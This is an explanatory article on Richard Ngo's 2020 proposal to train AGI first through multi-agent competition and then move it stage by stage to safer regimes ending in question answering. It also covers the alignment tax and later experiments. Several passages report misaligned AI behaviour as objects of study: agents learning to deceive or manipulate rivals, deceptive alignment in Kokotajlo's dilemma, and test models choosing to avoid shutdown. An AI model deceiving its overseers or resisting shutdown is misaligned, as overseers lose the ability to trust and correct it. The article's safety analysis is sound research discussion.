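# Richard Ngo's "Competitive safety via gradated curricula" (2020)

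## What did Ngo propose?

"Competitive safety via gradated curricula" is a short essay on how to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 May 2020. The kinds of training that seemed most likely to produce general intelligence also seemed most likely to produce something dangerous. Ngo suggested starting with the dangerous kinds and then moving the system by stages into safer ones. A developer who did this might get a safer system without using many more resources, which is what "competitive" in the title refers to.

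Ngo labelled the essay as brainstorming. It contains no experiments, and he did not try to justify its claims thoroughly. It is the third of six posts in his sequence *Shaping safer goals*, although he published it first. In the sequence, he looks for ways to give AI systems safer motivations through training, without relying on anyone to specify precisely what the systems should do. He warns that the techniques throughout the sequence are speculative and that he is not confident in any of them as research directions.

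### Pretraining, fine-tuning and rewards

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the network does. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on an example, measuring the error and adjusting the weights a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months so that it picks up broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it for particular uses. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, further training on narrower material such as a large collection of radiological images.

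In reinforcement learning, the developer decides what earns a reward, the system (usually called an agent) tries different actions, and training strengthens the behavior that tended to earn rewards. For an agent learning a video game, the reward may be just the score. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the post-training of language models, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

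### Why competition looked promising

An agent that never happens on a good result has nothing to learn from, and the more complicated the behaviour, the less likely it is to arise by chance. A curriculum addresses this by ordering training tasks or environments so that the early ones prepare the agent for the later ones. But somebody has to build all of those tasks, a bottleneck that Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) called the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They illustrate it with a person alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the exercise into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

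In competitive training, the opponent supplies the tasks. Whenever one player improves, the other faces a new problem, and solving it creates a new problem for the first. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, called this self-generated sequence an autocurriculum. Programs that mastered backgammon, Go and chess by playing against themselves benefited from one, since a copy of the program is always an opponent of about the right strength. But the process can stall in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where players may cycle through the same few strategies forever.

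Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI gave an example in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, eight months before Ngo's essay. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders were rewarded while all of them were out of sight and penalized when a seeker saw any of them; the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The agents got no reward for touching the objects, but after about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million games the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

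The researchers expected no new strategies after this, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which worked because of a quirk in how the simulation handled movement. The hiders responded by locking the boxes before they built anything. All of this came from one crude reward and opponents that kept getting better. The agents were still a long way from general intelligence. When Baker and colleagues gave them other tests, they beat untrained agents on several, but not by drastic margins.

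Human evolution was the bigger reason to take competition seriously. One theory that Leibo and colleagues discuss holds that our ancestors evolved intelligence mainly to manipulate one another and climb the group's hierarchy. As others became more intelligent, each individual had more to gain from greater intelligence, and this continued until anatomy stopped brains from growing. Ngo drew on the human example in *Multi-agent safety*, which he posted later in May 2020. He suggested that evolution resembles pretraining and a person's lifetime resembles fine-tuning. Natural selection rarely favoured the tasks that people now do for pay, but it did favour abstraction, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds, which let people learn most jobs in a few years. Similarly, agents that compete for virtual food might learn to form coalitions or work out the physics of their simulated world,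 and developers would care far more about those skills than about the food.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the next post in the sequence, Ngo put a "reasonably high probability" on developers training AGI among multiple agents. He also acknowledged gaps in the argument from evolution. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (July 2020), he observed that any creature able to wonder where general intelligence comes from must have arisen in an environment that produced it, so our own existence cannot tell us how rare such environments are. He also listed many peculiarities of human evolution and development that may have mattered, including cooked meat, dexterous fingers and long childhoods. In the discussion of that post, he agreed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came out after the essay on gradated curricula, had made the choice of training environment look less important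 than he had thought. GPT-3 had learned from text, without competing against other agents.

### The four regimes

Ngo's term for a kind of task or environment in which a system trains is a regime. He compares four, asking of each what would follow if the bulk of training took place there, perhaps with some fine-tuning afterwards. The list runs from the safest and most difficult to the easiest and most dangerous. "Difficult" here means difficult as a way of getting to AGI. "Safer" has a fairly modest meaning, which Ngo spelled out in reply to a reader of *AGIs as collectives*. The main arguments that AGI will be dangerous assume that it has certain properties, such as agency and unbounded goals, and a system is safer to the extent that it lacks them. (An agentic or goal-directed system is one that tends to plan and act in pursuit of outcomes, possibly large ones far in the future.)

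1. Question answering by a language model. A system from this regime has no experience of taking actions in the world and may not be goal-directed at all, so Ngo puts it at the safe end. He thought it the hardest road to AGI because many researchers expected a system to learn concepts much more easily by interacting with a world, if only a simulated one. In the jargon, interaction "grounds" the concepts: the word "box" means more to a system that has pushed boxes around.
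2. Reinforcement learning on a range of limited tasks, such as games. Here the agent does act, which grounds its concepts, and its goals are likely to be bounded, since the tasks are. The drawback is that it might do well only on the tasks it has practised. To get from there to general intelligence, developers would need a very sophisticated curriculum, and Ngo was not sure that any curriculum would do.
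3. Reinforcement learning on general tasks in large simulations, over long periods. An environment this rich gives the agent room to learn general skills and concepts. It also rewards the agent for developing large-scale goals, and this is where Ngo's serious worries begin.
4. Reinforcement learning in competition with other agents. The autocurriculum comes on top of everything else and could speed up the growth of general intelligence, as Ngo believed it did in humans. But an agent may learn from its rivals to deceive, manipulate or attack, and then treat people the same way.

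The feature that makes each successive regime on the list easier also makes it more dangerous. Acting in a world grounds concepts and gives the agent something to pursue. Long, open-ended tasks teach planning, and large-scale planning is what makes an agent's goals worth worrying about. The link may be even tighter for competition. If people did become intelligent by outmanoeuvring one another, then manipulation was part of how intelligence developed, and a developer could not simply produce the intelligence without it. Ngo states this ranking without fully defending it.

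### From competition to question answering

Ngo proposes going through the list backwards. Suppose a company places an untrained agent in a simulated landscape where many agents compete for food. The agent learns to forage, then to fight over what it finds, and perhaps later to bargain and bluff. Once it reaches a given level of competence, the developers take it away from its rivals and give it general tasks in a large simulation, such as running a farm through many seasons. After it again makes significant progress, they move it to limited tasks, such as games and puzzles, and finally, after further progress, to answering questions. Ngo does not say how much progress is enough or how to measure it, and a developer would have to settle both before trying this.

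A foraging agent and a question-answering system take different inputs and act in different ways. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, received the positions and velocities of the objects in view, and could move, grab objects and lock them in place, while a question-answering system takes in text and produces text. Ngo therefore expected developers to retrain the agent for new inputs and actions, and perhaps to modify its network architecture, as it passed from one regime to the next. They might add a pretrained language model to give the agent a start with language. They might also remove the parts of the network most responsible for goal-directed behaviour, if they could find them. These changes have to preserve the competence the agent gained in the earlier stages, because that competence is the only purpose of those stages.

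In what Ngo calls a gradated curriculum, developers rely more and more on safer regimes as training goes on, including regimes in which they could hardly have trained an AGI from scratch. Like an ordinary curriculum, it in a sense orders tasks by what the learner can manage, but it also orders them by the motives they are likely to encourage, so that the agent faces the tasks likely to encourage the worst motives while it is least capable. Few of the other details are essential. Ngo was happy for others to drop some of the four regimes or substitute new ones, and he did not insist on keeping exactly the same agent throughout.

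The proposal depends on two hypotheses both being true. The first is that safer regimes are hard mainly at the start of training. The second is that a system can lose dangerous traits it acquired in earlier regimes. Ngo offered some intuitions for the first and a possible remedy in case the second failed, but said he was uncertain about both. If only the first is true, the company in the example ends up with a very capable question-answering system that still has the habits of a bluffer. If only the second is true, the agent loses those habits but then improves so slowly that a less careful competitor overtakes it.

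Ngo called his proposal "a little counterintuitive" because developers already moved systems between regimes in the opposite direction. They commonly pretrained language models on text and then fine-tuned them, sometimes with reinforcement learning, so training went from more limited tasks to larger-scale ones. He was not confident that reversing this order would be useful, and suggested that he might be unsure because he was still confused about agency and goal-directedness. But he thought the idea was worth evaluating.

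Developers still pretrain models first and then apply reinforcement learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they increasingly surround the finished model with software that lets it plan, pursue goals and use tools. In the year before that report, a growing share of improvements came from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and a smaller share from making models larger. On Ngo's scale, a system built this way starts near the safe end and moves towards the dangerous end.

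## Would it make safety cheaper, and how much safety would it buy?

### The alignment tax

Making an AI system safe usually involves trade-offs, since tests delay its release, safeguards take engineers' time, and a cautious system may be worse at its job. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. (An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want.) *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the term's popularity to Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers. The title and argument of Ngo's essay address the same problem, though he did not use the term.

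Christiano explained in 2017 why it matters how much a developer has to give up for safety, given that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. If safe methods are much less efficient, a developer who adopts them alone falls behind, and whoever will accept the largest risk of catastrophe builds the most efficient systems. Governments could make everyone use the safe methods, but Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder still between countries, since a less careful rival could overtake any country that held its own industry back. He expected society to give up something for safety. The more it has to give up, the harder the coordination, and a really uncompetitive method would need coordination worldwide.

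His own standard was that safe systems should be as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources going to safety shrank towards zero as systems became more powerful. He also distinguished between getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements, and making it smaller. Ngo's curriculum is an attempt to make it smaller.

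### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, had described the difficulty a few months before Ngo's essay in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), where "prosaic" alignment means making AI safe with the kind of methods already in use. He conjectured that the best AI will come from training the best algorithms towards the best objectives in the best environments, and that a system lacking any of these will be much less competitive. In his example, the best known route to general intelligence is to evolve a population of giant neural networks in a large collection of video games, partly competitive and partly cooperative. The resulting systems reach the level of a dog, then a chimpanzee two years later, and a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that. A safety-minded developer, meanwhile, wants a system that debates important questions in front of human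 judges.

Under plan 1, the developer trains a system to debate from scratch. If the conjecture is right, skipping the video games will make the system much worse at finding the truth, if it can debate complex topics at all. Under plan 2, the developer trains the game-playing system first and then retrains it to debate. That keeps the intelligence, but the system may also keep goals it picked up in the games. Kokotajlo mainly feared deceptive alignment, in which a system with goals of its own behaves well in training because doing so serves those goals. He concluded that, to stay competitive, developers would have to create misaligned systems deliberately and then work out how to align them.

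Ngo's curriculum closely resembles plan 2. Both begin with competition and end with language, and both depend on retraining to change the system's goals (the second hypothesis). The main difference is when the retraining begins. Kokotajlo's developer starts retraining when the system is about as intelligent as a person, whereas Ngo would move the agent to the later training in stages, while it still had a lot to learn. Switching earlier gives the developer a less capable agent to retrain, but leaves more of the difficult training still to do.

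Readers of Kokotajlo's post suggested two solutions. One was to train an agent and a question-answerer together, so that the question-answerer always knows whatever the agent knows. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, would have played nearly as well if it had also been learning to answer questions. The commenter thought it probably would, with a slightly larger network and slightly more training. They expected problems if the agent was trained first and the answers were added later, because the answers would be "dumber" than the agent's behaviour. If that is right, an agent that learned to forage first and to answer questions much later might know things that its answers leave out.

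The other way out of the dilemma was to rely on language alone, since plan 1 is competitive if predicting text produces very capable systems that are not agents. Kokotajlo was sceptical at the time, but later wrote that pretrained language models are probably not agentic and that he should have been less sceptical. This makes Ngo's proposal less frightening, and also less necessary, because a developer who can get general intelligence from text doesn't need a dangerous start.

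### A worked example

Suppose that training has two phases, a start and a finish, and that every route leads to an equally capable system. In this example, with invented numbers, the dangerous route costs 20 units to start and 25 to finish, or 45 in all. The safe route costs 70 to start and 30 to finish, or 100 in all, which is 122% more. Now suppose the developer starts on the dangerous route, spends 5 units retraining the agent for its new inputs and actions, and finishes on the safe route. The total is 20 + 5 + 30 = 55, which is 22% more than the dangerous route alone.

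These figures are based on the first hypothesis, since nearly all of the safe route's extra units come at the start. If safe training were instead uniformly harder but still took 100 units in total, each phase would take 100/45, or about 2.2, times as many units as on the dangerous route. The safe finish would then take about 56 units, and the total with switching would be about 81.

| Route | Start | Switch | Finish | Total | Tax |
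|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous throughout | 20 | 0 | 25 | 45 | none |
| Safe throughout, hard mainly at the start | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 122% |
| Switching, hard mainly at the start | 20 | 5 | 30 | 55 | 22% |
| Safe throughout, uniformly harder | 44 | 0 | 56 | 100 | 122% |
| Switching, uniformly harder | 20 | 5 | 56 | 81 | 79% |

The curriculum saves something in both cases because it begins with the cheaper, dangerous form of training. But a tax of 79% would still put a developer at a serious disadvantage. The tax on a curriculum is the cost of switching plus the extra cost of a safe finish, divided by the cost of the dangerous route. In the favourable case that is (5 + 30 − 25)/45, or about 22%. The cost of starting safely isn't part of the calculation, so the tax can be low even if a safe start would be extremely expensive.

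The tax also depends on the length of the finish. If both finishes took ten times as many units, the tax would be about 20% in the favourable case and 115% in the other. Even the 20% tax would fail Christiano's standard, because it would level off there instead of shrinking towards zero. Ngo hoped only that moving to a safer regime "might not slow down" the system's progress very much.

### Cost, date and performance

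The example includes only the cost of training. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, defined three ways a system can keep up with its rivals. It is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as they do, cost-competitive to the extent that it is as cheap to build or run, and date-competitive if its developers can create it as soon as the others or not much later. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, used two categories instead. "Training competitiveness" is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing the whole lead, and "performance competitiveness" is whether the finished system could do the jobs that people want AGI to do.

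The curriculum looks efficient only if competition is an efficient way to start training. Hubinger examined a related proposal, partly based on Ngo's *Multi-agent safety*, for training agents in an environment that rewards cooperation and honesty. He warned that reinforcement learning in a complex environment could take considerably more resources than simple language modelling. The environment is difficult to simulate, and the agent has to generate its own experience and learns little from each piece of it. He added that this comparison doesn't matter if language modelling cannot produce anything powerful. Ngo's simulated competition likewise uses extra resources unnecessarily if language modelling is enough to produce powerful systems.

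Whether a delay matters depends on the kind of race. If the units in the example are weeks, the switching developer finishes ten weeks after a reckless one. Kokotajlo imagined a case in which one AI system suddenly improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage. In that case, a rival that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much. If AI instead transforms the economy over several decades, ten weeks hardly matter. The curriculum also creates a difficult choice in the middle of training. After 20 units, the developer has a promising but dangerous agent and can finish training it dangerously with 25 more units or safely with 35. A company with a comfortable lead can accept the extra ten units, but one that is level with its rivals has a strong reason not to switch.

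Performance is the proposal's weakest point, because the last regime is question answering and much of the work people want from AGI requires taking action. The loss would be small in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, where powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade and the side with the most capable AI advisers wins. In the slower scenario, billions of AGI agents come to dominate the economy, and a system that only answers questions would miss most of that market. Its developers could add software that lets it plan and use tools, as developers do with language models today. This would recover much of the lost performance but would also reduce the safety gained through training.

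### Is a question-answerer safe?

The first comment under Ngo's essay disputed that question-answering systems belong at the safe end of his list. It argued that a system that can reliably give directions to the bank needs a map and a way to find a path, while one that can write a good advertising slogan needs a model of human psychology and business and must be able to pursue long-term goals such as maximizing profit. The comment concluded that any good question-answerer already has the dangerous capabilities, and that the only extra safety comes from the difficulty of building one, since a system that doesn't work is harmless.

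An obvious remedy is to train the system purely to imitate human answers, but the commenter thought this might not limit it to human ability, because people are better at some things than others. If people can apply 10 units of "optimisation power" to most problems but only 2 to one particular problem, a system that learned a general method from the others might apply all 10 to that one, and so be far better at it than any person. The commenter compared such designs to a ramshackle contraption with several lumps of enriched uranium inside, which might run without the lumps colliding but contains everything needed for a disaster.

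This is a good argument that a capable question-answerer must be able to plan, but it is less convincing about what the system would do with its plans. A system could be excellent at working out a route to the bank for somebody who asks, without any tendency to want to get there itself. The ability is still dangerous if someone misuses it or connects the system to tools. But Ngo hoped that safer regimes would put less pressure on the system to become highly agentic, and the examples of the bank and the slogan do not show that he was wrong.

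A second commenter accepted Ngo's ordering but doubted that it was worth much. The commenter used made-up numbers to illustrate the choice, giving the options a 99.6%, 99.7%, 99.8% and 99.9% chance of ending in disaster. The commenter would take the 99.6% option, but would much rather have something radically different and orders of magnitude safer.

The reply to both was that opinions would depend on how likely people think a catastrophe from AGI is. Its author thought misaligned superintelligent agents were clearly bad news, but was much less persuaded by accounts of how an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, would become a long-term maximizer. The author found it quite plausible that an AGI could be much more intelligent than people and much less agentic, perhaps even if it were trained by reinforcement learning.

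The second objection depends heavily on how high the risk is to begin with. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.6% quadruples the chance of survival, but removes only 0.3 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% for a competitive agent and 5% for a question-answerer (also invented figures) would see a reduction of 15 points, and might think that well worth a 22% tax. That person and someone who starts from 99.9% could agree on everything in the worked example and still disagree about whether to accept the tax.

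### What developers pay now

Researchers who measure the tax in language models usually define it more narrowly than Christiano did. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, counts only the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, not delay or expense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

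Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied a sequence that resembles Ngo's in one respect: capability comes before safety. They took a language model that other researchers had trained to reason at length and fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired harmful requests with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on difficult mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 unseen harmful prompts.

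| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts. Both took less than 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, so in Kokotajlo's terms the tax was trivial in cost and date and almost entirely in performance. Losing performance did not always make the model safer, either. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain cut accuracy on the science questions from 49.49% to 41.41%, while harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

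Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable in this sequence, but later work suggests it is more likely a result of the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the trade-off to safety examples written by people or other models, which differ from what the model itself would produce. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples to suit the model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of safety. The damage also increased with the size of the mismatch. If that pattern holds more widely, a curriculum that takes an agent from foraging to text could do more damage, because that change is far greater than any in these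 experiments, and the 5 units for switching in the worked example may be much too low.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added safety material much earlier in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, with synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high making up about 1% of the training data. They then gave the models situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding the documents lowered average performance across seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

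These models are small, and picking the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. But the method is inexpensive, and developers may not have to restart pretraining to use it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) points out that pretraining from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every new model, but Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training.

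## Is dangerous training needed to get started?

In the worked example, switching kept the tax low only because safe training was hard mainly at the start, which is Ngo's first hypothesis. He offered three intuitions for it.

### Ngo's three reasons

Developers can make tasks in the safer regimes, language tasks and limited tasks, almost as hard as they like. For example, a system that has mastered school algebra can move on to research-level mathematics. Ngo conceded that inventing these tasks might take more work than continuing in the other regimes.

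An agent that is already intelligent also explores more easily. Suppose a puzzle requires ten correct moves, offers four options for each, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent that moves at random will solve it about once in a million attempts, while one that picks the right move 80% of the time will solve it about once in nine. If the designer misjudges the difficulty and makes the puzzle 20 moves long, the capable agent still succeeds about once in 87 attempts, but the random one succeeds about once in a trillion. Ngo likewise concluded that people can design tasks by hand more easily for a capable agent, because a wider range of difficulties will work.

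Finally, an agent that learns language after acting in a world already has grounded concepts to attach the words to. Ngo called this the most intuition-driven of the three, because many researchers seemed to believe in grounding but he had seen little justification for it in modern machine learning.

Later experiments support the point about exploration. In an experiment described in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), researchers trained a new language model on several rounds of next-word prediction, then alternated this with a summarization game with a reward. The reward did not rise in any of the four runs, and the models soon produced nonsense. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) reported that about 30 minutes of further training on a new game greatly improved an already capable agent, while training from scratch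 on the same game often failed completely.

But none of the three reasons requires competition. An agent could learn to explore and ground its concepts alone in a simulated house. The case for starting with competition depends on the separate claim that an autocurriculum speeds up the growth of intelligence.

### Helen Keller

Ngo illustrated the hypothesis with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before the age of two, wrote 12 books and took a degree in four years at Radcliffe, Harvard's sister college. He asked readers to imagine training an AGI from random weights on either everything a typical person sees and hears or only what reached Keller, mainly touch and words tapped into her hand. He thought the second would be significantly more difficult, because sparser data leave open many more possibilities for what the world is like. Yet Keller didn't learn many times more slowly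 than other people. Ngo thought this was because evolution had already "trained" her brain, so that she started with useful assumptions about the world. He called the example quite speculative, because he had no experience of being deaf or blind and had not looked into it very much.

A commenter replied that evolution can "design" but not train, so the training must have happened during Keller's life. She had seen and heard for more than a year before her illness, and had many more years to learn before college. This changes which stage provided the rich training, but an infancy with all five senses followed by an education through touch is still a rich start followed by a sparse continuation.

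Keller's example suggests that a learner with a good start can manage on much less information. It is weaker evidence about a system that stops acting and only answers questions, because Keller still walked around, handled things and asked for what she wanted. It also doesn't show which part of the start mattered, since evolution shaped her brain through finding food, avoiding falls and raising children as well as through competition. Ngo picked Keller because she succeeded, so her case is a poor guide to how often such a transition works.

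### Early reactions

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, reviewed the whole sequence later in 2020. Nicholas, who wrote the summary, agreed that the safety of multi-agent systems deserved more emphasis. He wanted researchers to develop safety benchmarks for such systems and then test Ngo's approaches on them. He said he would find the ideas much more convincing with evidence that they worked in current machine learning. Rohin Shah considered it plausible and important that powerful AI might arise through interaction among agents. He did not particularly expect any of the ideas to be substantially useful, but he wasn't confident that they would be useless, and he also wanted to see experiments.

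Oliver Sourbut, who worked with machine learning professionally, assessed the claim about capability in 2021. He found it "somewhat convincing" that open-ended training among many agents could produce general intelligence, and was quite concerned about the goals the agents would have. He cited natural selection as a case where a very simple training signal produced general intelligence, but only with enormous resources. He thought the artificial version would quite probably be "ludicrously inefficient", but computers were improving so quickly that he would not bet on it being useless.

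Sourbut also pointed out that anatomically modern humans and their predecessors lived much like other apes for tens of thousands of generations, and only slowly accumulated the knowledge that makes people so capable today. He expected agents that had to repeat this process by themselves to lag behind any system that could learn from documents and other products of human culture.

Ngo thought question answering might be enough to teach a well-prepared agent science and engineering, which involve a lot of abstract and symbolic reasoning. People often make technological progress through structured study, after exploring the world enough to understand what they read. But they also keep trying things and learning from the results. If an AI needs that feedback too, interaction with the world matters late in training as well as at the start, and a developer who moves an agent to question answering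 would lose valuable feedback.

### Text came first

OpenAI had tried something close to Ngo's starting point. Shunyu Yao, an AI researcher, recalled in *The Second Half* (2025) that the company initially planned to turn the digital world into a collection of games and solve them with reinforcement learning. It built Gym, a standard set of game environments, and then tried to turn the internet or the computer into a game with World of Bits and Universe. Its agents did very well at the video game Dota, but they never came close to browsing the web or using a computer, and agents that worked in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao concluded that the agents had lacked prior knowledge, which language pretraining could supply.

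DeepMind took the approach further with XLand, the simulated world in which Stooke and colleagues trained their agents from scratch. Up to three players competed or cooperated in landscapes that a program generated, and the training process kept changing the tasks as the agents improved. The resulting agent earned some reward in every test level that a person could solve, and performed well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag without practising them. This is good evidence that starting training among other agents can produce broad skills. But every XLand game used the same controls and the same small set of objects, in four shapes and three colours, and none of the games taught the agent to read.

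DeepMind's later agent learned in the opposite order. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a finished language model, and trained it on recordings of mostly human play in 3D video games. It could then carry out tasks in games it had never seen, whereas earlier agents trained from scratch had largely failed outside their training settings. The team found it crucial to mix some of Gemini's pretraining data into the gameplay, so that the model could still reason and hold a conversation. A gradated curriculum would have the same problem of forgetting, but mixing in earlier training material would suit it badly, because that material would be competition.

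Pretraining on text even gives models a head start in learning how competitors behave. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes models that learned to predict what happens next in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On Polymarket, a model trained from scratch needed 320,000 examples to become about as accurate as a text-pretrained model was after 20,000. In Diplomacy, more data closed the gap between the two kinds of model for turns with little interaction between players but widened it for turns with a lot. These comparisons don't count the text pretraining itself, but a developer has to do that only once. Agents that learn "from scratch" may also get help from text. The small networks in *ZeroHero* (2026), with up to 50 million parameters, imitated a larger language model's successful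 attempts before they learned from rewards.

Ngo was right that exploration is a serious obstacle for an untrained system, but predicting text hardly involves exploration. Training compares each prediction with the actual next word, so the model never has to find a rare reward by luck. Text also contains much of what people learned by exploring and competing, which is the advantage Sourbut described.

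So the ranking by ease was wrong. General ability came first from the kind of training that Ngo considered hardest, and reinforcement learning on longer and more open tasks came afterwards. In the worked example, if using text brings a safe start below 25 units, the route through competition takes more units and is also more dangerous.

We can't tell from the history whether a late move to safer training is easy, because developers have mostly moved the other way. The history does raise the possibility that safe training is easy at the start and gets harder later, the reverse of Ngo's hypothesis. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, asked models to write very simple programs in an obscure programming language. Given the rules and one example, GPT-4o wrote programs that correctly printed two-letter words 2% of the time, while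 o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, did so 71% of the time. That is a large gain from rewards after pretraining, but the problems that o1 practised were probably closer to Ngo's limited tasks than to long lives in a simulation. Developers also had a commercial reason to move towards open-ended tasks, since customers want agents that can do them.

### Starting in games or synthetic worlds

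Ngo suggested pretraining a system in a simulated environment to see whether this helps produce a better language model, which researchers could already have done in 2020. The closest experiments since then have each included only part of this.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, also used competition, but started with language models that were already trained. Each model played both sides of simplified poker, noughts and crosses, and a negotiation game, and received a reward for winning. After each model had trained for 400 steps, the researchers gave it eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning unrelated to the games. They also trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 expert games. The table shows average scores on the eight tests, in per cent.

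| Starting model | Before | After imitating experts | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for all five models. It also beat training against a fixed opponent, which stopped helping once the model learned to exploit the opponent's weaknesses. This supports Ngo's view of autocurricula and shows that skills from competition can carry over to answering questions, but it doesn't show that competition is a good way to start training. The gain was only 1.4 points for the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, so some of the larger gains may come from drawing out abilities the models already had.

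Han and colleagues argued for training with rewards from the beginning. On a small Go board, their agent that learned only from rewards won 66% of its games against one that first imitated expert players and then learned from rewards, with a mild penalty for straying from its imitation policy. It won 92% when the opponent's penalty was stricter. They suspected that pretraining on text holds language models back in a similar way. But they considered reinforcement learning from scratch in ordinary language infeasible, because a vocabulary of about 40,000 items allows roughly 10^46 sequences of just ten items. They proposed starting with synthetic tasks that use far fewer symbols and moving gradually to language. This resembles Ngo's order, although their aim was better reasoning and they didn't need the early tasks to be competitive. They left open which tasks to use and how to transfer the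 resulting skills.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the same researchers, took a step in this direction, using prediction instead of rewards. The team began with an untrained network and a very simple simulated world, a grid of 144 cells in which each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, which the network had to infer to predict what came next. After training on 164 million tokens (small pieces of data) from these grids, the network moved on to ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 6% lower than that of a model trained on text alone, and it reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times faster. In a comparison on web text, the grids were more useful preparation than 1.6 billion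 tokens of extra text.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, also began with untrained networks, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained them first on the output of simple programs, such as sorted lists. A model that started with a small amount of this data needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same prediction error.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether such gains last in larger models trained on much more text. They first trained new networks for 500 steps on sequences of interleaved brackets. On one mixture of text, a 3-billion-parameter model with this bracket training averaged 62.3 across ten tests after 63 billion tokens, while one without it averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket training took about 1% of the computation. At 7 billion parameters,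 the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but remained at the end of training.

The choice of early task mattered a great deal. Training first on removing duplicates from a list lowered scores by 7.2 points at 3 billion parameters, although Jiang and colleagues had found it helpful in smaller models. Yamaguchi and colleagues think the useful tasks teach a network to find a particular item far back in a sequence, which removing duplicates doesn't require. If so, a network can get some of the benefits of an early stage in a simulated world from a bracket exercise that takes little compute and has no agent and nothing to compete for.

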